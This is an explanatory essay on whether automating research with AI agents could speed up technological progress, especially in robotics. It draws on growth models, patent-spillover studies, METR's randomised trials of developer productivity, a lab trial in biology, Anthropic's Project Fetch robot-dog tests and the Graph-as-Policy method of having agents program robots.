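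That condition is hard to meet. Suppose β is 2.4 in both fields, one of the economy-wide values from Bloom and his colleagues, and the spillovers are equally strong in both directions. Then doubling the level of software would have to make hardware progress more than five times faster, and doubling the level of hardware would have to do the same for software. Engineers who borrow each other's tools and read each other's papers are unlikely to produce spillovers that large. But if AI agents do the research themselves, better software also increases research effort.

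### The condition for explosive growth

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general version of this model with many fields and automation. Growth in the general model becomes explosive if two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. In the technological loop, research and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research.

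The economic loop may matter a great deal for robotics. Better motors do little for a programmer directly, but they can help software development indirectly. If they let companies produce more with robots, some of the extra income can go into chips and AI research.

A short companion article by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, starts from AI companies' plans for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. It argues that the resulting abundance of intelligence could greatly boost technology outside AI and the production of ordinary goods. Its simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity (the point at which the equations give infinite values) within six years when software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5% automated.

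The 5% figure is more interesting because it implies that growth could take off while robots and laboratories are still far from fully automated. However, the simulation assumes that software research is completely automated, which is the hardest part. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't change the outcome as long as task automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's two growth paths, which differ by decades, depend on much the same condition.

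Nobody can yet put reliable numbers into the condition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) has its own condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but leaves to future work both estimating it with economic feedback loops and extending the model to separate sectors for software, hardware and data. The paper also calls for measuring returns to research when growth is not steady, which would help to show whether Bloom and his colleagues' exponents still hold when research effort jumps.

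### What patents show

If Weitzman was right about where ideas come from, most inventions should combine things that already existed. Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues tested this in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2014), using US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label what is new about each invention with codes from a list of about 161,000 technologies. Of the patents, 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

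About 60% of new patents combined classification codes in a way no earlier patent had, and this share barely changed in almost two hundred years. But new codes became much rarer after about 1870, and inventors since then have mostly combined known components in new ways.

The number of combinations in use grew in step with the number of patents, while the number of possible combinations grew far faster. This fits Weitzman's limit, where inventors have many more combinations to try than they have time or money to work on. But the data can't show whether combining makes technology advance faster, because a patent for the laser counts the same as one for a slightly better hinge.

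Inventions usually combine technologies from the same field or related ones. In about half of recent patents with several classification codes, all the codes come from the same broad class, up from about 30% in the decades after the Second World War. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, one of the most important in biotechnology, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

*Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018), however, found that US patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. This may be compatible with the result from Youn and colleagues, who count a set of codes as new even if every pair within it is familiar. *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies* (Clancy, 2018) argues that inventors use up the best combinations but also learn which components work together, which makes further inventions feasible. Agents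 could strengthen both effects, so a field might improve quickly for a few years and then run short of good combinations until someone makes a new kind of connection.

#### Spillovers between fields

The best evidence that progress in one field helps another comes from *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016), a study of 1.8 million US patents. It uses citations made between 1975 and 1994 to calculate how much each field built on every other field, and how long knowledge took to pass between them. It then predicts each field's patenting in 1995–2004 from earlier patents in the fields it built on, leaving out its own past patents.

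The predictions worked well. For example, coatings had a similar patenting rate to nuclear and X-ray technology in 1975–1984. Coatings drew heavily on a branch of chemistry that then grew quickly, while nuclear and X-ray technology drew on electrical measurement, which grew much less. After 1995, patenting grew twice as fast in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

Across all fields, the predictions explained 55% of the differences in patenting. Some of that is simply because large fields stay large. The predictions explained 14% of the changes within fields, which is a fairer test. When progress in other fields predicted 10% more patents, a broad field produced about 8.5% more and a narrowly defined one 3% to 4% more.

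These figures allow a very rough comparison with the two-field loop. If two fields responded to each other at the higher rate, a 10% gain in one would return to it as about 7%, and the successive gains would shrink toward zero, totaling 3.6 times the original. At the lower rate, the gain would return as about 1% and have almost no further effect. Both rates are below the threshold. But patent counts are a poor measure of progress, and people did the research in those years, so this comparison is weak evidence about fields where AI does the research.

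Spillovers also depend on how closely related the fields are. In *Innovation network* (2016), Acemoglu and colleagues found that a field benefits mainly from about ten other classes of technology, and that the connection weakens beyond those. William Kerr writes in his summary of the paper that advances can significantly affect nearby disciplines "but rarely those very far away". AI software is close to robot control, so a strong spillover there is plausible. The effect on gearboxes and alloys would probably be weaker, because they are further from AI software.

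Spillovers between fields also take time. A year after an invention, 62% of the patents that cite it come from its own patent class, compared with 51% after ten years. If knowledge took five years to pass in each direction between two fields, the feedback loop would complete only one cycle in a decade, however strong it was. Agents that read work from every field could shorten this delay, which might be one of their larger effects on the pace of technology.

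The whole result calls for caution because it holds only if the data include at least some computer and communication fields. It may partly describe the computing boom of the 1990s, which would make it more relevant to AI but less like a general law.

#### Loops in the patent record

In *Technology networks*, Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues (2018) looked for closed loops, in which progress in each field aids progress in another and eventually leads to more progress in the first. They divided patents from 1980 to 2011 into 121 fields and more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries. They linked one field to another if regions strong in the first were later strong in the second more often than chance would explain.

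At the start of the 1980s, the loops and the fields they fed accounted for about 10% of patents, mostly in chemistry and metallurgy. By 2010 they covered about half of all fields, including all of electricity, and close to 80% of patents. At the beginning, the average field in this group had about twice as many patents as the average field outside it, and by 2011 it had ten times as many.

This looks like mutual reinforcement, but the direction of causation is uncertain. A region with a growing electronics company may patent in one field after another because the company is growing. Links between active fields may also be easier to detect because those fields produce more data. In the simple model that Napolitano and colleagues use to interpret the network, any closed loop produces exponential growth, because the model does not include problems getting harder as technology advances. If problems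 do get harder, a closed loop produces exponential growth only if it is strong enough to offset the added difficulty.

### Why complicated machines improve slowly

More components allow more combinations, but dependencies between them can also make improvement harder. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) modelled a machine as a set of parts, each with its own cost. An inventor picks a part at random and tries a change, which gives new costs to that part and the others that depend on it, *d* parts in all. The inventor keeps the change only if the total cost of those *d* parts falls. According to MIT News, the team got the idea from energy technologies ranging from transistors to coal-fired power plants.

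After many attempts, cost falls in proportion to

attempts^(−1/(γ*d*))

where γ (gamma) is the difficulty of improving a single part. The total number of parts makes no difference to the long-run rate, but the number that change together makes a very large one. Take γ as 1. If every part is independent, making the machine ten times cheaper requires ten times as many attempts. If each change affects three parts, it requires a thousand times as many, and with four parts ten thousand. The case with three parts gives a cost reduction of about 20% for each doubling of attempts, close to what studies of real industries typically find for each doubling of production.

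Engineers can change some parts of most machines freely, but in the long run, the part that is hardest to change without disturbing others determines how fast the machine improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-part machine in which improving one particular part meant changing four parts at once, while improving any other part meant changing at most two. The part that required four changes came to make up nearly all of the machine's cost, and the machine then improved in rare, large steps.

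A robot arm has this problem because a heavier motor in the wrist gives the shoulder more to lift. The arm may then need a bigger shoulder motor, a stiffer frame, a larger power supply and a new control program. A thousand times as many design attempts would make an arm with *d* = 4 only about 5.6 times cheaper.

But the model assumes random trial and error, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better. An agent with a good simulator could check how the new wrist affects the whole arm before anyone builds it. It could also redesign the arm so that fewer parts depend on each other, which would speed up all later improvement, according to the model. The paper proposes testing the theory by comparing real designs with their cost histories but doesn't do so, so the exponents are more useful for identifying which machines will improve slowly than for forecasting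 their rates of improvement.

### What "convergence" can do for robots

People often call it convergence when several technologies come together, as computers, telephones and televisions did in the smartphone. Some argue that convergence will make robots improve explosively, because AI, sensors, batteries and motors are all improving.

This is partly right, because separate improvements to the same machine can multiply. A warehouse robot that attempts 100 picks an hour, succeeds at 60% of them and costs $10 an hour to run would make 6 successful picks per dollar. If its success rate, speed and running time per dollar each improved by 20%, it would attempt 120 picks an hour, succeed at 72% of them and cost about $8.33 an hour. It would then make 10.4 successful picks per dollar, an increase of 73% (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73).

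If all three keep improving by 20% a year, the robot gets 73% better every year. This is very fast, but the rate stays the same, so progress isn't accelerating. It also can't last, because the success rate would pass 100% in the third year.

The cost per hour is a further problem because it is a sum of costs that fall at different rates. Suppose the robot costs $30,000, split equally between software, electronics and mechanical parts. Suppose also, only for illustration, that software gets 50% cheaper each year, electronics 20% and mechanical parts 3%.

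| Year | Software | Electronics | Mechanical parts | Total | Fall in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 24% |
| 5 | $300 | $3,300 | $8,600 | $12,200 | 9% |
| 10 | $10 | $1,100 | $7,400 | $8,500 | 5% |

After ten years, mechanical parts make up 87% of the cost, and making the software free would save $10. For a dollar to buy 20% more running time each year, the hourly cost has to fall by about 17% a year. If the hourly cost falls at the same rate as the purchase price, it falls fast enough at first but too slowly by year five.

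A convergence argument can therefore justify expecting robots to improve faster than any of their components for some years, provided that the components multiply each other's value. Adding more improving fields to the argument doesn't justify expecting acceleration. Acceleration requires better robots to speed up the research that improves them, whether by running experiments, collecting data or earning money for more research, and this feedback has to be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. It also has to speed up improvement in the mechanical parts. If agents could raise the annual fall in the cost of those parts from 3% to 15%, the robot in the table would cost about $3,100 after ten years instead of $8,500.

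## Controlled trials of people working with AI

Economists can use growth theory to calculate what happens if AI adds a given amount to research effort, but they need other evidence to estimate that amount. Comparing the work people do with and without AI, or asking them how much time they save, can give badly wrong answers.

An engineer might use AI for routine jobs that take half an hour, such as converting data files, and debug a robot's control code by hand, which takes three hours. Comparing the average times would make AI look like a sixfold speed-up, even if it saved no time. Asking the engineer how much time AI saved isn't much better, because the answer depends on how long the job would have taken without AI, which nobody observed.

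A randomised controlled trial deals with both problems. Researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or for which tasks, and record how long the work takes. Hard tasks and slow workers are then about equally common in both groups, so AI is the likely explanation for any difference too large to be luck.

### METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early trial in which programmers wrote the same simple web server as quickly as they could, some of them with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type. Those with Copilot took 56% less time, a result that is often cited. But a basic web server is a textbook exercise, and the model's training data probably included many similar programs.

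*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers doing real work on open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse). They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 bug fixes, new features and other jobs they wanted to do anyway, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then determined whether they could use AI for each job.

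Fixing the list beforehand improved on earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both counts without getting more work done, by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the tasks took about two hours each. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer with AI than without it, though almost everyone involved had expected AI to save time.

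| | Change in time with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The confidence interval for the measured effect ran from 2% to 39% more time. The true slowdown could therefore have been very small, but the 20% time saving that the developers believed in was far outside the interval.

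The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would take longer. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, even after weeks of using it. Screen recordings showed that when they used AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster.

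The 19% slowdown is no longer a good measure of AI's usefulness. The models were far weaker than today's agents, and the developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add. Becker and colleagues said at the time that people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code might see large gains. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the speed-up developers believed they got and the measured effect is still a reason to distrust anyone's estimate of their own speed-up, even with better models.

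### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider its results unreliable, for reasons they give in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. More and more developers declined to take part because it meant doing half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged some too.

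Of the people who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) in surveys that they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

This had begun on a smaller scale in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones.

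Leaving out a single task can greatly lower the measured speed-up. One developer in the second trial described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose someone submits ten two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 4% of the time, and withholds one such job. The trial would measure a drop from 20 hours to 19.2, a speed-up of 1.04. With the withheld job included, the drop would be from 40 hours to 21.2, a speed-up of 1.9.

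The trial covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). These are speed-ups of 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include zero effect. METR believes the true effect was probably larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much had changed since early 2025.

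*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That supports METR's suspicion, since the tasks developers kept back were mostly ones where they expected AI to help a lot. Still, 12% is far below the twofold or threefold gains that many developers report. TFD also estimated a 25% speed-up for the developer who gained the most, but the highest of 57 estimates is probably partly due to luck.

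### Speed and value

Those larger claims appear in a survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and other technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents typically answered between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

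Both answers could be accurate, because AI changes which jobs people choose to do. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand, but that the project didn't really need. Similarly, the 20-hour job in the calculation above counts as 18 hours saved only if somebody would have done it without AI. For technological progress, the value of the extra work matters more than the hours it would have taken.

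There are also signs that people exaggerate the value. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold increase in value for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though in different people. About 2% of the people METR cold-emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

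The second trial probably understates the effect of AI in early 2026 and the survey probably overstates it, so the speed-up in coding could be anywhere from barely above 1x to about 3x.

METR's November 2026 pilot compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6. Nobody had a reason to refuse to take part, because everyone had AI. They also all worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back interesting tasks. But the pilot counted only the hours in which a person was actively working. It left out the time an agent spends running experiments overnight, even though the project has to wait for them to finish.

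### Hands-on work

All of this work happened on a computer. The best randomised evidence on physical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without a teacher or written instructions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people).

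The main test was whether people completed a core set of tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did, which is not a significant difference. But with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a real effect. The confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold.

Partial progress is more informative than completion, because many more people made some progress than finished. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Most plausibly, AI helped novices get started and get further, but seldom helped them finish.

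Models of that generation outperformed experts on written tests of biology. Those tests don't measure whether someone can physically carry out a procedure or notice that it is going wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. METR's developers, by contrast, continued to believe that AI was saving them time when it wasn't, perhaps because an extra twenty minutes of debugging is easier to overlook than a failed experiment.

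Installing a robot resembles this kind of work. Someone has to align the arm, route its cables and notice that a gripper is slipping, and a fluent explanation of how to do it is of limited help. But the trial tested beginners, who lack the experience to spot bad advice, working with models that gave advice through a screen. Skilled technicians might gain more or less, and the trial didn't test agents that operate the equipment themselves. Anthropic's Project Fetch, in which two small teams programmed a robot dog, one with Claude and one without, is closer to robotics but much too small to measure an average effect.

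### Why trials stay small

None of these trials timed an engineering project from the order to the finished product, because such a trial would usually need too many projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a simple trial needs roughly 16 × (*s*/*d*)² projects in each group, where *d* is the difference in average time and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much project times vary. If the standard deviation for robot cells is half the average time, a speed-up of 1.2, which shortens the average project by a sixth, requires 16 × 3², or 144, robot cells in each group. A speed-up of 2 requires only 16. Trials of whole projects are therefore practical only if the effect is very large or a company installs hundreds of similar systems. METR needed only 16 developers because the tasks were short and each developer did some with AI and some without.

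METR points out that better AI makes trials more expensive, because the group without AI needs more and more time to do the same work as the group with it. If METR repeated its 2025 trial with 246 week-long tasks, to match today's best agents, and paid participants $150 an hour, the half of the tasks done without AI would cost 123 tasks × 40 hours × $150, or about $740,000.

Slow trials also test models that are out of date by publication. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after their trial began. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows more than fourfold in that time. A null result is therefore weak evidence about the models available when people read it. The observation that hands-on work is harder for AI to assist may hold for longer, because that difficulty depends less on how much the model knows.

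Making a trial larger doesn't solve these problems. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied about 31,000 preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal publishes them. They randomly chose half of the preprints and sent their authors AI-written feedback in June and August 2024. Over the next month, those authors posted 12.55% more revised versions than the others. Few authors revise a paper in any given month, so this was about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effect was concentrated among early-career researchers and people outside English-speaking countries, who may get less feedback from colleagues.

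Many authors may never have opened the email, so the feedback probably had a larger effect on those who read it. But revising a paper does not necessarily improve it or speed up discovery. The trial can detect a very small change in behaviour across 150 fields, but it does not measure whether any of those fields advanced.

### From tasks to the pace of a field

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so it misses anything that affects both. If an engineer uses AI to find a better way for robots to grasp cables and publishes it, engineers without AI benefit too, and the comparison leaves out most of the gain. A trial can also miss bottlenecks that appear only when AI is widely used. If a few developers write code twice as fast, their colleagues can still review it all, but if every developer does, reviewers may fall behind and much of the gain would be lost.

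These trials also studied people using AI as a tool, whereas the forecast of a century of progress in a decade assumes that agents do nearly all the thinking. As agents take over whole tasks, the human time per task approaches zero, so the measured speed-up can become very large even if the whole project barely gets faster.

Estimates for a whole company have to come from evidence other than controlled trials. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded this November, from internal data and interviews with staff, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Observational studies of developers can also follow an entire firm for months, but without random assignment it is harder to tell how much of any change is due to AI.

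## Experiments in which AI programs an existing robot

A coding agent can write a first program for a robot arm in minutes, but preparing a robot for a new job usually takes engineers far longer. To lift brackets out of a bin, the arm needs software that finds a bracket in the camera image, chooses where to grip it, plans how each joint should move to keep the arm clear of the bin, and recovers when a bracket slips. Engineers have to assemble these parts again for each new application, as Lorica explains in *I changed my mind about world models* (2026). Because the parts affect each other, if the gripper closes on air, the fault may lie in the camera software, the grasp or the planned movement. A program that works in the laboratory may also fail under a factory's lighting, so someone has to test it on site.

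Manufacturers can justify this effort for spot welding, where a robot repeats the same motions for years. *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what it calls variational automation, where the robot and its workplace stay the same but the objects vary in shape and position, as in parcel sorting. Engineers have to do even more work to make robots reliable in these jobs. If agents could do most of that work, robots would pay off in many jobs that are now too small or varied to automate.

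### Project Fetch

Anthropic has tested its models on part of this work, using a four-legged robot that anyone can buy. In August 2025, the company randomly split eight of its staff, none of whom had much experience with robots, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to make its robot dog fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a control program the team had made, and finally without anyone steering it.

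In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the team without Claude completed six. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude ruled out the easiest way to connect because of wrong information online, and still had no connection at lunchtime. The organisers eventually gave them a hint. Once connected, they wrote their control program faster than the team with Claude, but it showed the operator only occasional still pictures, while the other team's program streamed video.

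Before the experiment, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported in *Project Fetch* this June that Opus 4.7 had done most of the tasks alone in each of three runs. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task.

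| | Team without Claude, 2025 | Team with Claude, 2025 | Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| The same four, plus detecting the ball | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

On the four tasks, Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team with Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without it. Those speed-ups are relative to beginners, who spent much of their time working out how to connect to an unfamiliar robot. An engineer who had used the same model of robot before might have needed only minutes to connect.

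The 2026 test also left out two steps. Claude couldn't hold the manufacturer's controller, and the researchers didn't time a person using Claude's control program to bring the ball back, though they confirmed that the program worked. Claude again failed to make the robot retrieve the ball autonomously, which was the goal of the exercise. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it toward the starting point, but with too little control. People steering by hand could return the ball because they saw it drift and corrected the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience programmed autonomous fetching, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think that current models very likely could do it too, given more time and better scaffolding. Nobody has yet measured a speed-up for the complete project, because neither the teams nor Claude finished it.

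The 2025 experiment also can't show how much Claude helps people on average, because it had only two teams and one team's mistake accounted for a large part of the result. The team with Claude was also faster in the warm-up, when it wasn't using Claude, because it happened to get the only physical controller while the other team had to download a phone app. Anthropic adds that its staff use Claude every day, so losing it probably disoriented them more than it would have other people.

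The comparison between models is stronger. In about ten months, Claude went from being unable to connect to the robot to finishing five tasks in 12 minutes, though Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics skills. However, the tasks only required software that sends commands to a robot that can already walk, not the low-level program that moves its legs.

### How Graph-as-Policy works

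Industrial robots must handle objects reliably thousands of times, which is harder than finding a ball once. Early in 2026, researchers from NVIDIA and three American universities tested how well twelve leading models could write robot control programs. In a single attempt, none of the models wrote a program as reliable as those written by humans, according to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks*.

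Graph-as-Policy, developed mainly at UC Berkeley and NVIDIA, gives the agents more structure and many more attempts. The robot's program is a graph, or network, of linked modules. Each module does one job, such as taking a picture, finding a pan in it or moving the gripper, and passes its result to the next. An agent can therefore replace a faulty module without rewriting the rest.

In one of the tests by Chen and colleagues, a robot arm has to make popcorn by turning on a stove, putting a pan on the burner, waiting, and turning the stove off. An engineer supplies the instruction in ordinary English, 3D models of the objects, and the range of positions they might be in. One agent divides the job into stages. Other agents build a small graph for each stage from a library of 51 skills, which include recognising objects, choosing grasps and planning motions. The first agent joins these graphs,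 and an automatic check looks for bad connections, such as a module that needs a position but receives an image.

The agents then build a simulation from the 3D models and run the graph on many versions of the task at once, with the pan in different places. Before and after each module runs, the system records where the objects are and what is touching what, so the agents can find the module that failed. They can change its settings, reconnect it, rewrite a short script or swap in another skill. They keep a change only if it doesn't lower the success rate or slow the robot down on 100 new versions of the task.

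The first popcorn graph succeeded in 33% of simulated runs because the robot often failed with the pan, though it could work the knob. The agents replaced the grasping skill, set the vision module to detect the handle rather than the whole pan, and adjusted where the arm put the pan down. Ten rounds of changes took at most 150 minutes and raised the success rate to 94%. The finished graph runs on a computer beside the robot, without an agent. On a real arm, it made popcorn in 18 of 20 trials.

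Chen and colleagues compared their method with TiPToP, a system that plans a robot's actions without writing a new program for each job.

| Task on a real robot | Graph-as-Policy | TiPToP |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular grocery item in a basket | 25 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Pack groceries | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Make popcorn | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Some of this advantage comes from the skill library rather than the agents. In simulation, TiPToP succeeded on 24% of grocery orders with its own vision and grasping software, and on 53% with modules from the library. Graph-as-Policy reached 97%.

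A more useful comparison is between the agents' program and one written by a human expert. In a simulated crate-washing job, two arms had to lift a crate off a stack, turn it over and put it on a washing machine's table. The agents' program succeeded in 143 of 150 trials, and the expert's in 148. Over three hours of continuous work, the agents' program handled 55 crates and the expert's handled 58. These results are close, but the comparison doesn't include the hours spent developing each program, so it doesn't measure any speed-up in the engineering.

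The robots are still too slow for most factories. The real arm took 67 seconds on average for a single pick-and-place, while Chen and colleagues put the industrial standard at about 7. In simulation, the agents raised the rate for grocery orders from about 50 an hour to 124, which is still only a quarter of the industrial standard. They did this without losing reliability, partly by using a program that needs less computation to find the basket.

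Small failure rates also add up in longer jobs. When the robot had to plug a USB-C cable into seven sockets one after another, it made 64 of 70 insertions but completed all seven in only six of ten runs.

It is unclear how much the graphs themselves matter. When Chen and colleagues let a single agent write ordinary code instead, the success rate fell to zero, but they were using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Stronger agents may put little of their plan into the graph. *TAMPAgent* (2026) describes another group's version of Graph-as-Policy for a robot that moves around while handling objects. In the runs the group inspected, the agent had one all-purpose graph built, which looked at the scene, performed one action and looked again. The agent ran this graph up to 179 times in a single episode and kept the plan in its own conversation. This gives up a major advantage of the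 method, since a finished program can repeat a job without further calls to a coding model, as *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes.

### From a video to a warehouse

For the popcorn test, someone had to supply 3D models. In November 2026 the Berkeley and NVIDIA team presented a version in which an AI model builds the simulation from a video. The team gave OpenAI's Astra model a physics simulator and a short clip of a real robot wiping ink off a metal bar with a sponge. Within an hour, Astra built a simulation that closely matched the clip, including how the sponge deformed, according to the Dutch news report *Onderzoekers testen robotcode met AI-agents in simulaties* (WATTBA, 2026). Agents used the simulation to write and improve a control program with Graph-as-Policy, which worked on the real robot.

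In another attempt, the robot pushed the bar over. How hard a robot can push the bar without toppling it depends on the bar's weight, which, as Lorica notes, the AI couldn't reliably infer from the video. A video of the bar falling contains some of the missing information, so the researchers gave it to the AI, which used it to correct the simulation and the program for another try. Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who leads the work, told interviewers that this gave him goosebumps. WATTBA and Lorica describe individual runs and give neither a success rate nor the result of the retry, so the wiping test shows that the whole process can work, but not how often it does.

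Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, has tried the approach on parcel-sorting robots in its customers' warehouses. Lorica reports that agents analysed 500 events from the robots' records and developed three possible improvements in about ten hours. Ambi then tested all three in warehouses for ten days. Two made the robots slower. The third raised throughput by 4.2 parcels an hour, and Ambi installed it on about 30% of its US fleet. WATTBA cites the company's figure of more than 15,000 extra parcels per robot a year, which is consistent with the hourly gain if a robot works about ten hours a day.

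The gain of 4.2 parcels an hour is less than 1% of the sorting rate of 500 an hour that Ambi Robotics gave in an earlier company post. The mix of parcels changes from day to day, and without a margin of error it is hard to know how much of such a small gain came from the new software.

Suppose engineers would have needed ten days to do the analysis that took the agents ten hours. The analysis would then have gone 24 times faster, but the whole cycle would have shrunk only from 20 days to about 10.4, a speed-up of 1.9 times, because the warehouse tests would still have taken ten days. Ambi couldn't safely have skipped those tests, since two of the three ideas were bad. Agents can, however, supply many more ideas to test, and a company with a large fleet can test them at the same time.

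### Whether robots need far more data

Many robotics companies hope to avoid programming a robot for each job by training a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. If one such model could learn to do almost anything, as language models have learned to write about almost anything, engineers would have much less to assemble. Roboticists disagree about whether enough training data exists for this.

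In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Training robots requires video paired with a record of the motor commands that produced each movement, and this data is rarer. People usually create it by steering a robot through a task repeatedly. The largest such dataset Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and took nearly a year to collect. At that rate, collecting as much robot data as the vision-language model was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

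The calculation shows the size of the gap better than it predicts when the gap will close, because data collection can speed up. Goldberg favors putting robots to work on narrow jobs and saving what they record. By 2025, Ambi Robotics' machines had gathered 22 years of data in four years. The company expects its fleet to pass 57 years of total operating time by the end of 2026. If that total doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years in about 11 years. However, tens of thousands of years of parcel sorting would teach a robot little about folding laundry, and nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models did.

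Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1970s, thinks the companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit them in forms that keep what matters to people. Nobody has done this for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and video captures none of what they sense. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, though she could still see.

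Brooks concludes that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away. He has a stake in this, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors keep asking him why it doesn't build humanoids. His argument also implies that progress could be faster if researchers learn to record touch. He mentions one attempt at MIT, where a person wears a glove attached to a robot hand and controls its fingers while sensors in the hand record what it touches.

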